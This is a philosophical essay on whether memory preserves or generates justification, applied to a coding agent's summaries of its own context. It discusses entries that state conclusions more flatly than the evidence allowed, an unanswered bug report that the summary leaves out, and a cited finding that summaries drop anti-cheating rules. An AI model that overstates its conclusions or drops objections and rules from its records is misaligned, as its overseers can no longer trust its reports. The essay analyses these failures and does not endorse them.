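*About Time (and Place and Memory)* notes that conservatism entails the retention thesis, because if every retained belief has some justification, so do those that were justified to begin with. This is why Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, can list McGrath among the preservationists although McGrath says he rejects preservationism. McGrath rejects the further claim that a belief stays prima facie irrational if it started out that way. In the notation used earlier, the Hannibal belief has a W1 too low for rational belief and a W2 high enough for it, which contradicts the anti-generation thesis.

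Owens objects that nobody makes a belief more rational just by holding it. He compares belief with decision. If I decide to do something and it then becomes obvious that it would be a terrible idea, my decision gives me no reason to do it. He can also accept much of what McGrath says about Hannibal, since he can grant that it is reasonable for you not to reconsider the belief but deny that the belief is justified. McGrath replies that only people can be rational, so calling a belief rational just means that someone is rational in holding it.

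The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. In a later chapter, *The justification of memory beliefs*, McGrath distinguishes a belief's historical justification from a person's justification for retaining it. An agent's developers have reason to care about both. Whether the agent should stop and repeat its profiling runs depends on its justification for retaining its conclusion. The historical justification is the support those runs gave to rewriting the cache module, and it bears on whether warrant survives compaction.

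### Entry (b) without the profiling runs

Entry (b) places the memory leak in the cache module, without the "probably" that the three finished runs called for.

On Dummett's view, one can remember only what one already knew. The agent did not know that the leak was in the cache module, so the summary cannot maintain that knowledge, even if the leak turns out to be there. At most, the agent knew that the leak was probably there, which is not what the entry states.

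Naylor's view requires only a justified belief that the agent still holds, not knowledge. The three runs still justify what they justified before, although no trace of them remains. The agent is therefore still prima facie justified in believing that the leak is probably in the cache module, and may act on that belief, for instance by looking there first. But the runs never justified the flat statement that the leak is there, and forgetting them does not justify it either.

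Owens also requires the belief to be held continuously. If a person gives up a belief and later regains it by reflecting that she used to hold it, he counts it as a different belief with a different justification. The same would be true of an agent that accepted entry (b) only as evidence of what it used to think.

Even if the belief is unbroken, its force has to come from the evidence. The hypnotist example suggests testing this by asking whether the entry would have been different if the evidence had been. If the runs had pointed to the network code, the model would presumably have named the network code, so the entry's content depends on the evidence. But if the model would have written the same unqualified sentence after two finished runs, or after four, the entry's force does not depend on it, which is a malfunction by Owens's standard. The agent may be reasonable in not reopening the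 question, since nothing in its context casts doubt on the entry, but its belief is stronger than its evidence ever warranted.

Conservatism requires only that the agent already believed the statement, which has an odd result. When the agent first reads entry (b), it has no earlier belief in the flat version to retain, but one step later it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem that Frise raised, in which a demon creates an exact mental duplicate of an ordinary man. Conservatism cannot explain why any of the duplicate's stored beliefs are justified when he is created, but it can a moment later, though nothing in his mind has changed.

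McGrath restricts the view in two ways that might help. Belief gives no support if the person could easily construct a defeater from what she still has in mind, or if she has special information about her past evidence. If the note "fourth run did not finish" is in its context, the agent could see that the flat statement goes too far. Without the note, neither restriction applies, and the agent may rationally keep a stronger belief because it has less information.

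A referee put a similar case to McGrath. You have several times seen your brother-in-law with a woman you don't know, and you come to believe that he is cheating on your sister. On McGrath's view, holding the belief adds nothing to its support while you remember what you saw, but does add support if you take a pill that erases those memories. McGrath admits that this is counterintuitive. He replies that you need not be more rational after taking the pill than before, and that you may have lost other things of value, such as knowledge or reliability. This is a fair defence of a theory about when a person should change her mind, but it also implies that an agent can rationally keep a belief after losing much of what its developers want from its memory.

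The entry would be easier to defend on all four views if the model had written "The memory leak is probably in the cache module." The agent may well have known that much, the runs justified it, the wording matches the strength of the evidence, and the agent already believed it.

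## Lackey: a belief can be better warranted when remembered than when formed

Dummett, Owens and Naylor deny that remembering a belief can make it better supported than it was before. McGrath's example of the Hannibal belief counts against them only if that belief has become justified, and many philosophers would say it has not, because it was false and came from an unreliable source. Lackey's examples are harder to dismiss because the people in them believe something true that a reliable person told them.

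Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, rejects the principle that a person knows that p by memory at time T2 only if (i) she knew that p when she first acquired the belief, at T1, and (ii) she acquired that knowledge at T1 from a source other than memory. The principle also has versions for justified belief and rational belief. Lackey argues that clause (i) is false. If it is, clause (ii) is also false, since nobody can acquire knowledge at T1 without having it at T1.

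Senor points out that a person might recall an old hunch just as she receives good evidence for it, and preservationists have no reason to deny that her belief is then justified. In the principle, "by memory" therefore has to mean that she recalls the belief and gains no further support for it. Read this way, the principle looks much like the anti-generation thesis, except that the thesis compares amounts of prima facie warrant. Lackey's principle is about knowledge and justified belief in the ordinary sense, which a person lacks if she has an unanswered reason for doubt. Losing such a reason, or defeater, could therefore produce a counterexample to the principle without affecting the thesis.

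### Arthur, Nora and Clifford

Arthur's aunt Lola correctly tells him that the mayor takes bribes. She is generally reliable, and she heard it from the mayor's secretary, who is reliable too. But the media are covering up for the mayor, and every newspaper and broadcast reports that the accusation is false. Arthur and Lola never follow the news, so they miss these reports. Later the cover-up becomes public knowledge, and they miss that as well. Arthur goes on believing what Lola told him.

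In Lackey's view, Arthur did not know about the bribes at first, because the denials gave him a normative defeater. Senor defines this as a proposition that counts against a person's belief and that she would have believed if she had behaved responsibly. A responsible Arthur would have seen the denials and believed them. Once the cover-up is public, a responsible Arthur would know that the denials were false, so the defeater is gone. Arthur has learned nothing new, yet Lackey concludes that he now knows by memory something he did not know before. The case bears only on knowledge. Graham and Lyons note in *The Structure of Defeat* that Lackey is discussing knowledge, not justification, when she lets evidence count against people who should have had it but did not.

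Nora is usually careful about whom she believes, but at college a couple of friends convince her that atheists are unreliable. Another friend, Calvin, is an atheist and an extremely reliable source. One day he tells her that Hitler had a Christian upbringing. Caught off guard, she believes him without thinking of his atheism or her view of atheists. Several years later she no longer believes that atheists are unreliable, because she has forgotten the belief, not because she learned it was a prejudice. She still believes what Calvin told her.

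Nora's defeater was a belief of her own, which Lackey calls a doxastic defeater. At first, it prevented Nora from knowing what Calvin had told her or being justified in believing it. Now the defeater is gone, and she still has a belief that came from a reliable source whom she had good reason to trust. Lackey concludes that Nora has gained both justification and knowledge. As Senor stresses, the case challenges preservationists only if nothing else has changed. If Nora had met some trustworthy atheists, she would have new evidence, and preservationists could accept the improvement.

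In the third example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a driver called Clifford passes construction work on the freeway while his mind is on other things, and he forms no belief about it. Later his friend Phoebe asks whether the work has begun. He recalls what he saw and only then believes that it has. His belief is justified and he did not hold it before, so memory seems to be its source.

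Sven Bernecker objects that memory gave Clifford a belief but no new reason for it. As soon as Clifford saw the work, he had a reason to believe that it had begun. Philosophers call this propositional justification, and a person can have it for something she has never considered. Clifford later gained doxastic justification, meaning that he held the belief for a good reason. Senor accepts such examples, as he accepts the case of Owens's witness. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, defend a more ambitious claim, using evidence that people remember unseen parts of an event, but their claim is about memory adding new content rather than improving an old belief.

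### Whether a forgotten doubt still counts

Senor makes two replies to the cases of Arthur and Nora, and the second does not depend on the first. The first is that Nora still lacks knowledge because her old doubt still defeats her belief. Lackey had anticipated this kind of objection and argued that Nora has no defeater left. She has no doxastic defeater, since she no longer believes that atheists are unreliable. She has no normative defeater either, since that belief was unjustified to begin with, so it can't be something she ought to believe now.

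This argument assumes that only a defeater that exists now can defeat a belief now. Senor says preservationists have no reason to accept this, because they already hold that his evidence about Ford's Theater still supports his belief even after he forgets that evidence. If forgotten evidence can still support a belief, he argues, a forgotten defeater can still defeat one.

Goldman's theory of justification, process reliabilism, gives this reply some independent support. It holds roughly that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that forms or maintains it. Memory takes an earlier belief as input and gives the same belief as output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliabilists count the output as justified if the input was justified and the process tends to give true outputs when its inputs are true. If Nora's doubt made her original belief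 unjustified, her later belief does not meet this condition, however good her memory is. But the condition is only sufficient, so her later belief might still be justified in some other way.

Senor compares Arthur's case to that of a buyer who doesn't pay sales tax. Smith has $25,000, which exactly covers the price of a car but not the 10% sales tax. The contract gives him a week to pay the tax to the local assessor, so he buys the car, but he never pays the tax. Two months later the authorities repeal it. Smith could now buy the same car legitimately, but he is still culpable for having bought it as he did and for enjoying it without paying what he owed. Senor suggests that, likewise, a change in what the media report does not repair the belief Arthur formed earlier.

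The analogy is not very persuasive, because it is about blame for a past act. Whether Arthur knows about the bribes today depends at least partly on his position today. A reliable person told him about them, what she said is true, and no public report now contradicts it. Still, if the later reports had confirmed that the mayor was innocent, Arthur would have missed those too, so he is right partly by luck.

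Lackey replied to Senor in *Why memory really is a generative epistemic source* (2007). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that forgetting evidence and forgetting a defeater can affect justification differently. If so, we may learn little about Nora's case from our judgement that Senor is still justified in his belief about Lincoln. According to the same source, Lackey also argues that someone who knows they are generally careful about what they believe has support for a remembered belief of uncertain origin, even if they have forgotten a defeater for it.

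The point about carefulness suggests one explanation of the asymmetry. When a careful person forgets her evidence for a belief, her carefulness gives her reason to think the evidence was good, which partly makes up for the loss. When she forgets a reason for doubt, her carefulness gives her reason to think there was no serious doubt, so it does nothing to restore the one she lost. However, this support comes from what she knows about herself, and the anti-generation thesis allows a belief to gain support from a source other than memory. So Lackey may have shown why Nora can reasonably keep her belief without showing that memory created its warrant.

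The slogan "garbage in, garbage out", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Alexander Jackson, fits the Hannibal belief well, since a six-year-old's word was a poor reason to believe anything about the Punic Wars. But Nora's belief came from Calvin, an excellent source, so the slogan fits it badly. She stored good testimony in memory, along with a bad reason to distrust it.

### Whether memory created the support or uncovered it

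In his second reply, Senor grants for the sake of argument that Arthur and Nora end up with knowledge, but denies that this would make memory a source of warrant in the way that perception is. In his example, he sees a piece of parchment in a museum. It looks red, and he believes that it is red. A notice beside it says the piece is lit by red light, which gives him a reason to doubt his eyes. In fact, the notice belongs to yesterday's exhibit and the light is white.

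Perception's only role in this example was to give him prima facie warrant. The notice then defeated that warrant, but this was not a failure of perception. Senor concludes that a source generates warrant if it generates prima facie warrant. To show that memory does so, Lackey would need a belief that lacked prima facie warrant at first and acquired it by being stored. Arthur's and Nora's beliefs had it from the beginning, because each came from someone they could reasonably trust. Forgetting may have removed what defeated that warrant, but it did not add to the warrant itself.

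As earlier, let W1 and W2 be a belief's prima facie warrant before and after, and let U1 and U2 be its ultima facie warrant at the same times. If Lackey is right about Nora, U1 is too low for knowledge and U2 is high enough, but W2 = W1. The anti-generation thesis is only that W2 ≤ W1, so Nora's case is consistent with it. The principle Lackey attacks concerns U, and her cases refute it if she has judged them correctly. Senor has therefore protected the anti-generation thesis but not this principle.

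In a note to the same reply, Senor says he believes that memory can sometimes add warrant without producing a new belief, though not in Lackey's cases, and that a carefully stated preservationism can allow for this. In *Preservation and generation* (2017), he also accepts that memory can produce both new beliefs and new warrant, but argues that this is not typical and that memory is best understood as mainly preservative.

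Both of his 2007 replies assume that Nora's prejudice defeated her belief at first. Graham and Lyons deny that a groundless doubt can do that. Lackey thinks it can because holding a belief together with a doxastic defeater for it makes a person's beliefs incoherent, which is irrational whether or not the defeater is justified. Graham and Lyons agree that Nora has to change something, but point out that giving up either belief would restore coherence. They argue that if one rests on strong evidence and the other on none, she should give up the groundless one. They compare her case to that of a person who irrationally believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Given that belief, it would make sense for him to put his hand in the tank, but it does not follow that doing so is rational.

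On their account, a defeater is evidence against a belief or against its support, and a groundless belief is not evidence of anything. If they are right, Nora was justified all along, and forgetting her prejudice improved neither W nor U.

Lackey might answer that the prejudice had some grounds, since Nora's friends talked her into it. If they gave her reasons that were misleading but good enough for her to believe, then her doubt did count against her belief about Hitler. But Lackey argued that Nora has no normative defeater now because the doubt was unjustified from the start, and she could no longer say that. She needs a doubt that is strong enough to defeat the belief at first but so poorly supported that Nora has no obligation to keep it. A doubt can be both only if incoherence by itself defeats a belief, which Graham and Lyons dispute.

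### Two compactions that resemble Lackey's cases

An agent can be in much the same position as Arthur. Suppose a reliable engineer tells the coding agent that the new database accepts 500 connections at once. The vendor's website wrongly lists the limit as 100. The agent has instructions to check the website before relying on any such limit, but it does not. When the context fills, the model writes a summary that includes "The new database accepts 500 connections." A few hours later the vendor corrects the website, and the agent does not see the correction either.

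By Lackey's reasoning, the agent did not know the limit at first but knows it now. The change came from the vendor's correction, which removed the defeater and would have done so even if the agent had kept its entire history word for word. The summary only kept the belief available until the website changed. Arthur's memory did the same for his belief, so his case is a weak example of memory creating warrant.

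An agent's case is like Nora's only if the compaction itself removes the doubt. Suppose that early on, without evidence, the agent comes to treat all code comments by former contractors as unreliable. Later it reads a comment, written by a careful and accurate former contractor, saying that the nightly backup starts at 4:00. The agent believes the comment without connecting it to the earlier doubt. The model then writes the entry "The nightly backup starts at 4:00", leaving out both the doubt and the commenter's name.

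Lackey would say that the entry is better warranted after the compaction than before. Senor's first reply implies that the entry is still unwarranted because of a baseless prejudice that the agent no longer has. That is hard to accept. More plausibly, the comment was good evidence throughout, as Graham and Lyons' account implies, and the agent's only mistake was the doubt. If so, compaction made the agent's beliefs more coherent but didn't change how well the belief about the backup is supported.

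### The missing bug report

Entry (d) is different because the doubt the model left out was well founded. According to the entry, a library is thread-safe, meaning that several threads of a program can use it at the same time without corrupting each other's data. Let's say the agent believed this on the basis of the library's documentation. It had also seen a user's bug report of corrupted data after two threads used the library at once, and had found no answer to the report.

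The bug report could count against the belief without proving that the library was unsafe. In an example from Graham and Lyons, David is indoors when Edwina calls from outside to say that it is raining. Fiona then calls from outside to say that it is not. David has no reason to trust one over the other, so he should stop believing that it is raining, but he should not conclude that it is dry. Likewise, the agent should have stopped relying on the library's thread safety until it had looked into the report. The documentation gave the belief prima facie warrant, but the report took away at least some of its ultima facie warrant.

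The summary omits the bug report, so the model no longer receives it. *KVMem* (2026) describes the general problem: because compaction loses information, two different histories can produce the same summary, and a model given only the summary cannot determine which one produced it. Let H1 be the agent's actual history, which includes the bug report, and let H2 be the same history without the report. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, then C(H1) = C(H2). In H2 the agent never had a reason for doubt, so entry (d) has ultima facie warrant. Does it have the same warrant in H1 once the summary has omitted the report?

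A generativist can hold that memory sometimes creates warrant without holding that forgetting a defeater always increases it, so they do not have to say that entry (d) gained warrant when the agent forgot the bug report. Lackey's argument that Nora has no normative defeater also relied on her doubt having been unjustified, whereas the agent's doubt was justified. Lackey could even treat the bug report like the denials in Arthur's case, which prevented him from knowing about the bribes because he should have seen them, although he never had. The report may still be in the library's public list of known bugs and in the agent's stored transcript. If a responsible agent would check the list before sharing one copy of the library between threads, the report is still a normative defeater, and entry (d) is defeated as Arthur's belief was before the cover-up came out.

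This answer shows that the agent lacks knowledge, but it leaves open whether the entry has become justified, because Lackey uses unseen evidence only in discussing knowledge. It also seems to require that the report still exists somewhere. If a user had described the bug in a message that nobody kept, no check would find the message. Senor's first reply covers that situation, because on his view a good reason for doubt still counts after every trace of it is gone.

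Feldman and McGrath have to accept more of the uncomfortable conclusion, since they hold that a forgotten defeater no longer bears on what a person should believe. An example with invented figures shows what is right about their view. Suppose an agent has built up 100 entries over many tasks, each stating, based on documentation, that some library is thread-safe. For 80 of them it found no bug report, and 76 of these are true. For the other 20 it found one, and 10 of these are true.

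| What the agent can see | How confident it should be |
|---|---|
| No bug report, in a history that would include one if the agent had found it | 95% (76 of 80) |
| A bug report | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Only a summary that always omits bug reports | 86% (86 of 100) |

If the summaries omit every report, all 100 entries look alike, and an agent that knows these figures should be 86% confident of each. The agent's reasonable confidence in an entry that had a bug report has then risen from 50% to 86% because the agent has less information. Feldman and McGrath are right that this can happen. It does not conflict with the anti-generation thesis, since the documentation supports the entry no better than it did before. But the agent is worse off because it can no longer tell which 20 libraries it ought to test.

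The figures also bear on Lackey's point about careful believers. A person who knows that she is careful can take the fact that she remembers no objection as a sign that there was none. An agent can reason like this only if its summaries usually keep objections. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what a summary keeps depends on what the model judges important when it writes the summary, and that errors can't be detected from the compacted context alone.

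Evidence suggests that such losses are not random. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined programming benchmark tasks with three rules against cheating: agents could not copy the reference program, could not use the internet, and had to write an original implementation. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the losses grew with further compactions. In records of real users working with agents, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build.

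These findings concern rules, not doubts, so they do not show that models tend to omit bug reports. But an unresolved bug report, like a prohibition, gives the agent a reason not to do something, and it may leave no trace in the code the agent is writing. If models omit objections more often than the claims they bear on, a summary without objections is only weak evidence that the agent found none. An agent that knew this would have little of the support Lackey attributes to careful believers. Measurements of how often hedges survive compaction are more direct evidence on this question.

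### When the agent itself left the objection out

Nora's doubt faded without her doing anything, but the agent's model had the bug report in its context when it wrote the summary. Whether that matters depends partly on why the model left the report out. If the agent had established that the bug affected only an older version of the library, it had already answered the objection. In that case, entry (d) had ultima facie warrant before the compaction, and leaving out both the objection and the answer did not remove that warrant.

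In the original example, the agent had no answer to the report, so leaving it out resembles what the philosopher Michael Williams, quoted by Graham and Lyons, calls negligently ignoring important counterevidence. Williams considers a belief reached this way irresponsible and so not justified. According to McGrath, a person may be to blame for having a belief because he was careless yesterday, but not for retaining it today if he is no longer careless and does not remember having been. Similarly, the agent went wrong when it wrote the summary, but may do nothing further wrong when it relies on it.

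The evidence about the library is the same whoever removed the report. If a storage fault had deleted that one sentence from a good summary, the documentation and the bug report would bear on thread safety exactly as they do now. But Lackey's verdict could depend on who removed it. A normative defeater is something the agent would have believed if it had behaved responsibly, and a responsible agent would have kept an unanswered bug report in its summary. So Lackey can count the report against entry (d) even if no copy survives, because the agent lacks it through its own negligence, but she could not give that reason if a storage fault had deleted it.

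This also answers the worry that a generativist would let an agent improve the warrant of its beliefs by deleting objections to them. Lackey can reply that the agent ought to have kept the evidence against a belief, so that evidence still counts. Otherwise, an agent could obtain ultima facie warrant for anything with some evidence in its favour by leaving the evidence against it out of its summaries. A drawback is that two agents with identical summaries may differ in warrant because one wrote its summary carelessly and the other lost a sentence by accident.

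Some philosophers would still hesitate to call a belief unjustified when the believer has forgotten what was wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Dogramaci that the purpose of calling beliefs unjustified is to promote trustworthy testimony, and that criticising a person who has forgotten why she formed her belief will not achieve this. That may be true of Nora, who can do little about a lapse at college that she no longer remembers. It is less plausible for an agent, because its developer can respond to the criticism by instructing the model to record every unanswered objection in its summaries.

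## The present-evidence view: only what the agent has now can justify it

On the present-evidence view, only what a subject has now can directly justify a belief now. Naylor and Senor, by contrast, both let evidence that the agent has lost, such as the profiling runs or the bug report, still affect what it is justified in believing. Philosophers call the present-evidence view a time-slice theory and its rivals historical theories. If the view is right, compaction ends the warrant that the agent's earlier work supplied. If the agent may still rely on a summary entry, it has a new warrant, which comes from the entry and whatever else is in its context.

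### Two agents with the same context

The main argument for this view starts with two imagined subjects who have different pasts but are exactly alike now, with the same beliefs, experiences and apparent memories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems that they must be justified in believing the same things, in which case their different pasts don't affect justification. Although this is only a thought experiment for people, anyone could set up such a case with AI agents.

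Suppose one coding agent traces a memory leak to the cache module by careful profiling, and another only guesses that the leak is there. Both then happen to write the same summary, word for word. If both agents run on the same model, it now receives the same text in both cases and computes the same probabilities for what to write next. Nothing in the second agent's context could prompt it to be more cautious than the first. If we said that only the first agent may rely on the summary, we would be giving the second advice it cannot follow.

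Defenders of the view agree that careful profiling matters, because it is a good way to get true entries into a summary. But they think it gives an entry no further support once the agent has lost the results. They can also claim their theory is simpler, because it explains what a subject is justified in believing at a given time without mentioning any other time.

Nobody thinks that an agent is justified in believing something today because it will find good evidence tomorrow. Some defenders of the present-evidence view ask why evidence that the agent had yesterday, but has since lost, should directly support the belief either. One answer is that yesterday's evidence caused the belief, but it is not obvious why a cause should also provide support. Burge's argument about long proofs suggests a better answer. A conclusion depends on the steps a reasoner has already taken, and never on steps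 she has yet to take, which is a reason to treat past and future evidence differently.

### Seeming to remember

John Pollock held that a person who has forgotten her grounds for a belief still has a prima facie reason to hold it, because she seems to remember it. On his view, seeming to remember is what now justifies Senor's belief about Lincoln, whichever teacher or textbook it came from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three explanations of why seeming to remember something might justify believing it. The justification may come from what the experience is like, from the way the impression persists even when evidence contradicts it, or from the reason it gives the person to think she was justified in the past. Only the third carries over easily to an agent, since it doesn't require the agent to have experiences. A summary entry is evidence that an earlier process reached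 a conclusion. If that process is fairly reliable, the entry is also evidence that the conclusion is true.

McGrath objects that people often reason from remembered beliefs without seeming to remember them. This objection has less force for an agent reading its summary, because every entry is in its context whenever it acts. Teroni argues that the theory fails for remembered facts and that different kinds of memory need different accounts.

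Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, distinguishes two versions of the view. On a direct theory, an apparent memory is enough to justify a belief unless the person has reason to distrust it. On an indirect theory, the person also needs a reason to think that their memory is reliable. Weatherson argues that the indirect theory leads to a vicious regress, because a person can only know their memory's track record by relying on their memory. An agent may be able to avoid this regress, because its developers could measure how often its summaries are correct and put the figure in its instructions, which the agent receives word for word after each compaction. The agent would then have to trust its developers about how reliable its summaries are, but it would not have to rely on the summaries themselves to know this.

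On Michael Huemer's mixed view, a remembered belief is justified only if the person was justified in adopting it and has been justified in retaining it. Seeming to remember something can justify her in retaining a belief or adopting a new one, but it can't make up for a lack of justification when she first adopted the belief. If a man came to believe out of spite that his neighbour was a thief, his belief remains unjustified however vividly he now seems to remember that it is true.

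Huemer's view therefore treats the two coding agents differently, since one adopted its belief on good evidence and the other guessed. It also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a third agent never had an opinion about the leak, but finds the same sentence in its summary because its model made a mistake. If a summary entry can count as a seeming memory, the third agent can be justified in adopting the belief, while the agent that guessed is not justified in keeping it. Yet neither has better evidence than the other about where the leak is.

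### What a flat entry is worth

If an entry is evidence, we can ask how strong it is. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that, apart from the summary, the agent has no more reason to accept a certain claim than to reject it. Its summaries include claims of this sort in 90% of cases where they are true and 20% of cases where they are false. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 90 true claims and 20 false ones would get into a summary. The probability that a claim is true, given that it appears there, is therefore

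90 / (90 + 20) ≈ 0.82.

Now suppose that before compaction the agent was 95% confident of one claim and 60% confident of another, and that its evidence supported those figures. The model summarizes both claims without qualification and leaves out the evidence. On the present-evidence view, the agent should now be 82% confident of each, so compaction has lowered the confidence it should have in the first claim and raised the confidence it should have in the second.

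This conflicts with the retention thesis if a belief needs a probability of at least 0.9 to be warranted, because the first belief was above that threshold and is now below it. If the threshold is 0.8, the second belief has become warranted. Whether that violates the anti-generation thesis depends on whether the summary counts as memory or as a new source of support. At any threshold, either both beliefs are now warranted or neither is.

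Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, usually hold that a person should start from her previous probability for a claim and revise it as evidence comes in. This suggests that the agent should have started from 0.95 or 0.60 instead of even odds. A present-evidence theorist needs a rule that refers only to the present. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to find such a rule have failed, and then sketches a new one. But no rule could help this agent start from 0.95, because that figure is no longer in its context.

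The agent must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. An entry with these error rates multiplies the odds of a claim by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). If the entry survived a second compaction and the agent treated it as fresh evidence, its confidence would rise to about 95%, and after a third compaction to about 99%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Huemer and Sven Bernecker both consider it a mistake to let each act of remembering add justification in this way. A present-evidence theorist can agree, because the model copied the second entry from the first, so the second provides no further evidence about the leak and may even contain a new copying error.

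Levelling can be partial, even among flat entries. An agent might know that its statements about configuration values usually come from reading a file, while its fault diagnoses usually involve inference. It could then trust "The timeout is 30 seconds" more than "The memory leak is in the cache module". But this knowledge would not help it tell a well-supported diagnosis from a poorly supported one.

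### Barnett on diaries and memories

In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett argues against what he calls the diary model of memory, on which recalling a conclusion is like reading it in an old diary. You first learn that you seem to remember the conclusion, and whether you may believe it depends on your reasons for trusting what you seem to remember. Barnett attributes versions of the model to Roderick Chisholm, Feldman and Pollock. Pollock argued that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and concluded that by the time someone reaches the end of a long argument, its first premises are no longer among her reasons.

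In Barnett's objection to the diary model, you form one belief for good reasons on Monday and another for bad reasons on Tuesday. On Wednesday you recall both beliefs without thinking of your reasons, although you have forgotten nothing. The model implies that the two beliefs are now equally justified. Barnett thinks only the first is justified, because your reasons for each belief are still the ones you started with, even when you aren't thinking about them. Since you still have the bad reasons, you could also see that they are bad and give up the second belief.

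This apparent argument against levelling doesn't apply to a levelled summary, because the reasons are gone. Barnett discusses this situation too. In one example, you wrote two conclusions in a diary years ago, one reached for good reasons and the other for bad ones. You have since forgotten both the conclusions and the reasons. Today you read the conclusions, but not the pages explaining them, and believe both. Barnett accepts that in this case the two beliefs are equally justified.

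Barnett argues that you can't be justified in believing the first entry but not the second. If you were, you would be justified in withholding belief from the second, since some attitude to it must be justified. You could then justifiably accept one entry and not the other. But that would be irrational, because you have no reason to trust either entry more. Barnett applies the same argument to a person who hears one claim from Sherlock and another from Clouseau, and has no evidence about which is the better detective.

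Barnett also concludes that it makes no difference whether the bad entry is your own fault. This counts against the suggestion that an agent's negligence in writing a summary can make its later belief unjustified. It also doesn't help that the reasons are still on another page, because what you are justified in believing depends on the reasons you have, not on those you could easily get. By the same standard, a full transcript on disk gives the agent no support for an entry until the agent opens the file.

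Weatherson thinks that most present-evidence theorists can also answer the objection about Monday's and Tuesday's beliefs. In his view, having once judged something to be true adds nothing to your evidence while you still have the evidence you based that judgement on. On Wednesday you still have your bad reasons for the second belief, so having once drawn the conclusion does not support it. The objection therefore works only against those who, like Pollock, limit a person's evidence to what she is thinking about now.

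### An error that leaves no trace

Thomas Kelly thinks the past matters even when the evidence really is gone. In *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology*, he compares two diners who want to leave a 20% tip. One has a bill for $15.50. She works out that 10% is $1.55 and doubles it to get $3.10. The other has a bill for $13.50, 20% of which is $2.70, but he miscalculates and also gets $3.10. By the time they finish, both have forgotten the amount of the bill and are in the same state of mind. Kelly judges that the first diner is justified in believing that 20% of her bill is $3.10, and that the second is not justified in believing the same about his. If Kelly is right, what a person is justified in believing depends on more than their present state.

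A defender of the present-evidence view can reply that both diners are justified. If the second diner seems to remember working out the answer correctly, and has no sign of a mistake, it is hard to see what else he should believe. When he forgot the bill, he also lost the only thing that could have made him doubt the answer. Kelly could stipulate that the figure simply comes to mind, and that neither diner seems to remember calculating it correctly. But then it is less clear that even the first diner is justified.

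The diners may seem different partly because one is right and the other is wrong. We can make both right by giving the second diner a bill for $15.50 and having him make two mistakes that cancel out. He still doesn't know how much to tip, because he got the right answer by luck. But it is no longer so obvious that his belief is less justified than hers.

Kelly's explanation also has a difficulty with time. He holds that a person who reasons well from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion, at least if she gains no further evidence. Suppose the first diner finishes her calculation, but a phone call distracts her before she forms any belief about the answer. She may be justified in believing it a few seconds later, but surely not after five years without thinking of it. Her past reasoning is the same at both times, so if her justification has expired, the explanation must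 include something about her later state. A present-evidence theorist will suggest that her later state is all the explanation needs.

An agent that miscalculates a limit and then loses the inputs is in the second diner's position. It may not be at fault for relying on the result, but it can no longer find the mistake by checking the arithmetic. It could still do that if its summary had kept the inputs with the result.

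### Weatherson: remembered facts as evidence

Weatherson questions the assumption that two people who are alike now must have the same evidence. He knows that the White Sox won the World Series in 2005. He was in Australia and did not see it, and he has forgotten how he found out. In his view, the victory became part of his evidence when he learned of it, and memory has kept it there. He can therefore reason from the victory itself, without having to infer it from the fact that he seems to remember it.

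A well-known puzzle appears to favour the present-evidence view. The guardians of Shangri La toss a coin to decide whether a traveller, Hugh, will arrive through the mountains or by sea. If he comes by sea, they will replace his memories of the journey with false memories of the mountains. Hugh knows the plan. He comes through the mountains, and nobody touches his memory. Many philosophers think that once he arrives, he should still be only 50% confident that he came that way. The present-evidence view explains why, since he would have the same apparent memories in either case. Weatherson's alternative explanation is that the guardians' plan gives Hugh a reason to distrust his memory.

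Weatherson then changes the story. Before setting out, each traveller must eat a yeast spread, either Vegemite or Marmite. Sati has always preferred Vegemite, so she chooses it and goes by the mountains. Only travellers who choose Marmite face the coin toss. If it sends them by sea, the guardians give them false memories of coming by the mountains and of always having preferred Vegemite. This happens to Joe. In Shangri La, Sati learns of the scheme, and we can suppose that Joe does too. They have matching apparent memories, but Weatherson judges that Sati knows she came by the mountains, whereas Joe should not be very confident that he did.

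A present-evidence theorist would give Sati and Joe the same advice, based on how often such memories are true. Suppose that 50 of every 100 travellers choose Vegemite, and that the coin sends 25 of the others by sea. Then 75 travellers have memories like Sati's, and for 50 of them the memories are true, so Sati and Joe should each be two-thirds confident that they came by the mountains. Weatherson would object that Sati's evidence includes her having always preferred Vegemite, so she may leave people like Joe out of the calculation. Each side's figure depends on its own account of what evidence Sati has, so the case is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already share Weatherson's judgement about her.

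Weatherson is inclined to restrict his theory so that a past belief supplies evidence now only if the person knew it to be true, has not since received significant evidence against it, and has no undefeated reason to distrust her ability to preserve information. He tests this on an imaginary double, Nairb. Hackers altered the results in Nairb's web browser, which led him to believe that the Houston Astros won in 2005, and he has since forgotten where he got the belief. Since the Astros lost, their victory can't be part of his evidence. The best candidate Weatherson can find for that evidence is Nairb's apparent memory, though he is not happy with this answer.

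This concession greatly narrows the disagreement about summaries. Of the five entries in the coding agent's summary, the agent clearly knew only (a), the timeout. The other four do not record known facts of the kind that, on Weatherson's view, memory keeps. Any support these flat statements now have must come from something else, such as their presence in the summary.

### Whether levelling is a flaw

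Levelling, or giving every entry the same confidence, is correct for a reader who has only flat statements. Suppose a summary contains 100 entries, none marked with a confidence level. Before compaction, the agent was 95% confident of 62 of them and 60% confident of the other 38, and its confidence was accurate. About 59 of the first group and 23 of the second are true, for a total of about 82. An agent that is now 82% confident of each entry has the right confidence for the summary as a whole, and it cannot do better on any single entry without looking further.

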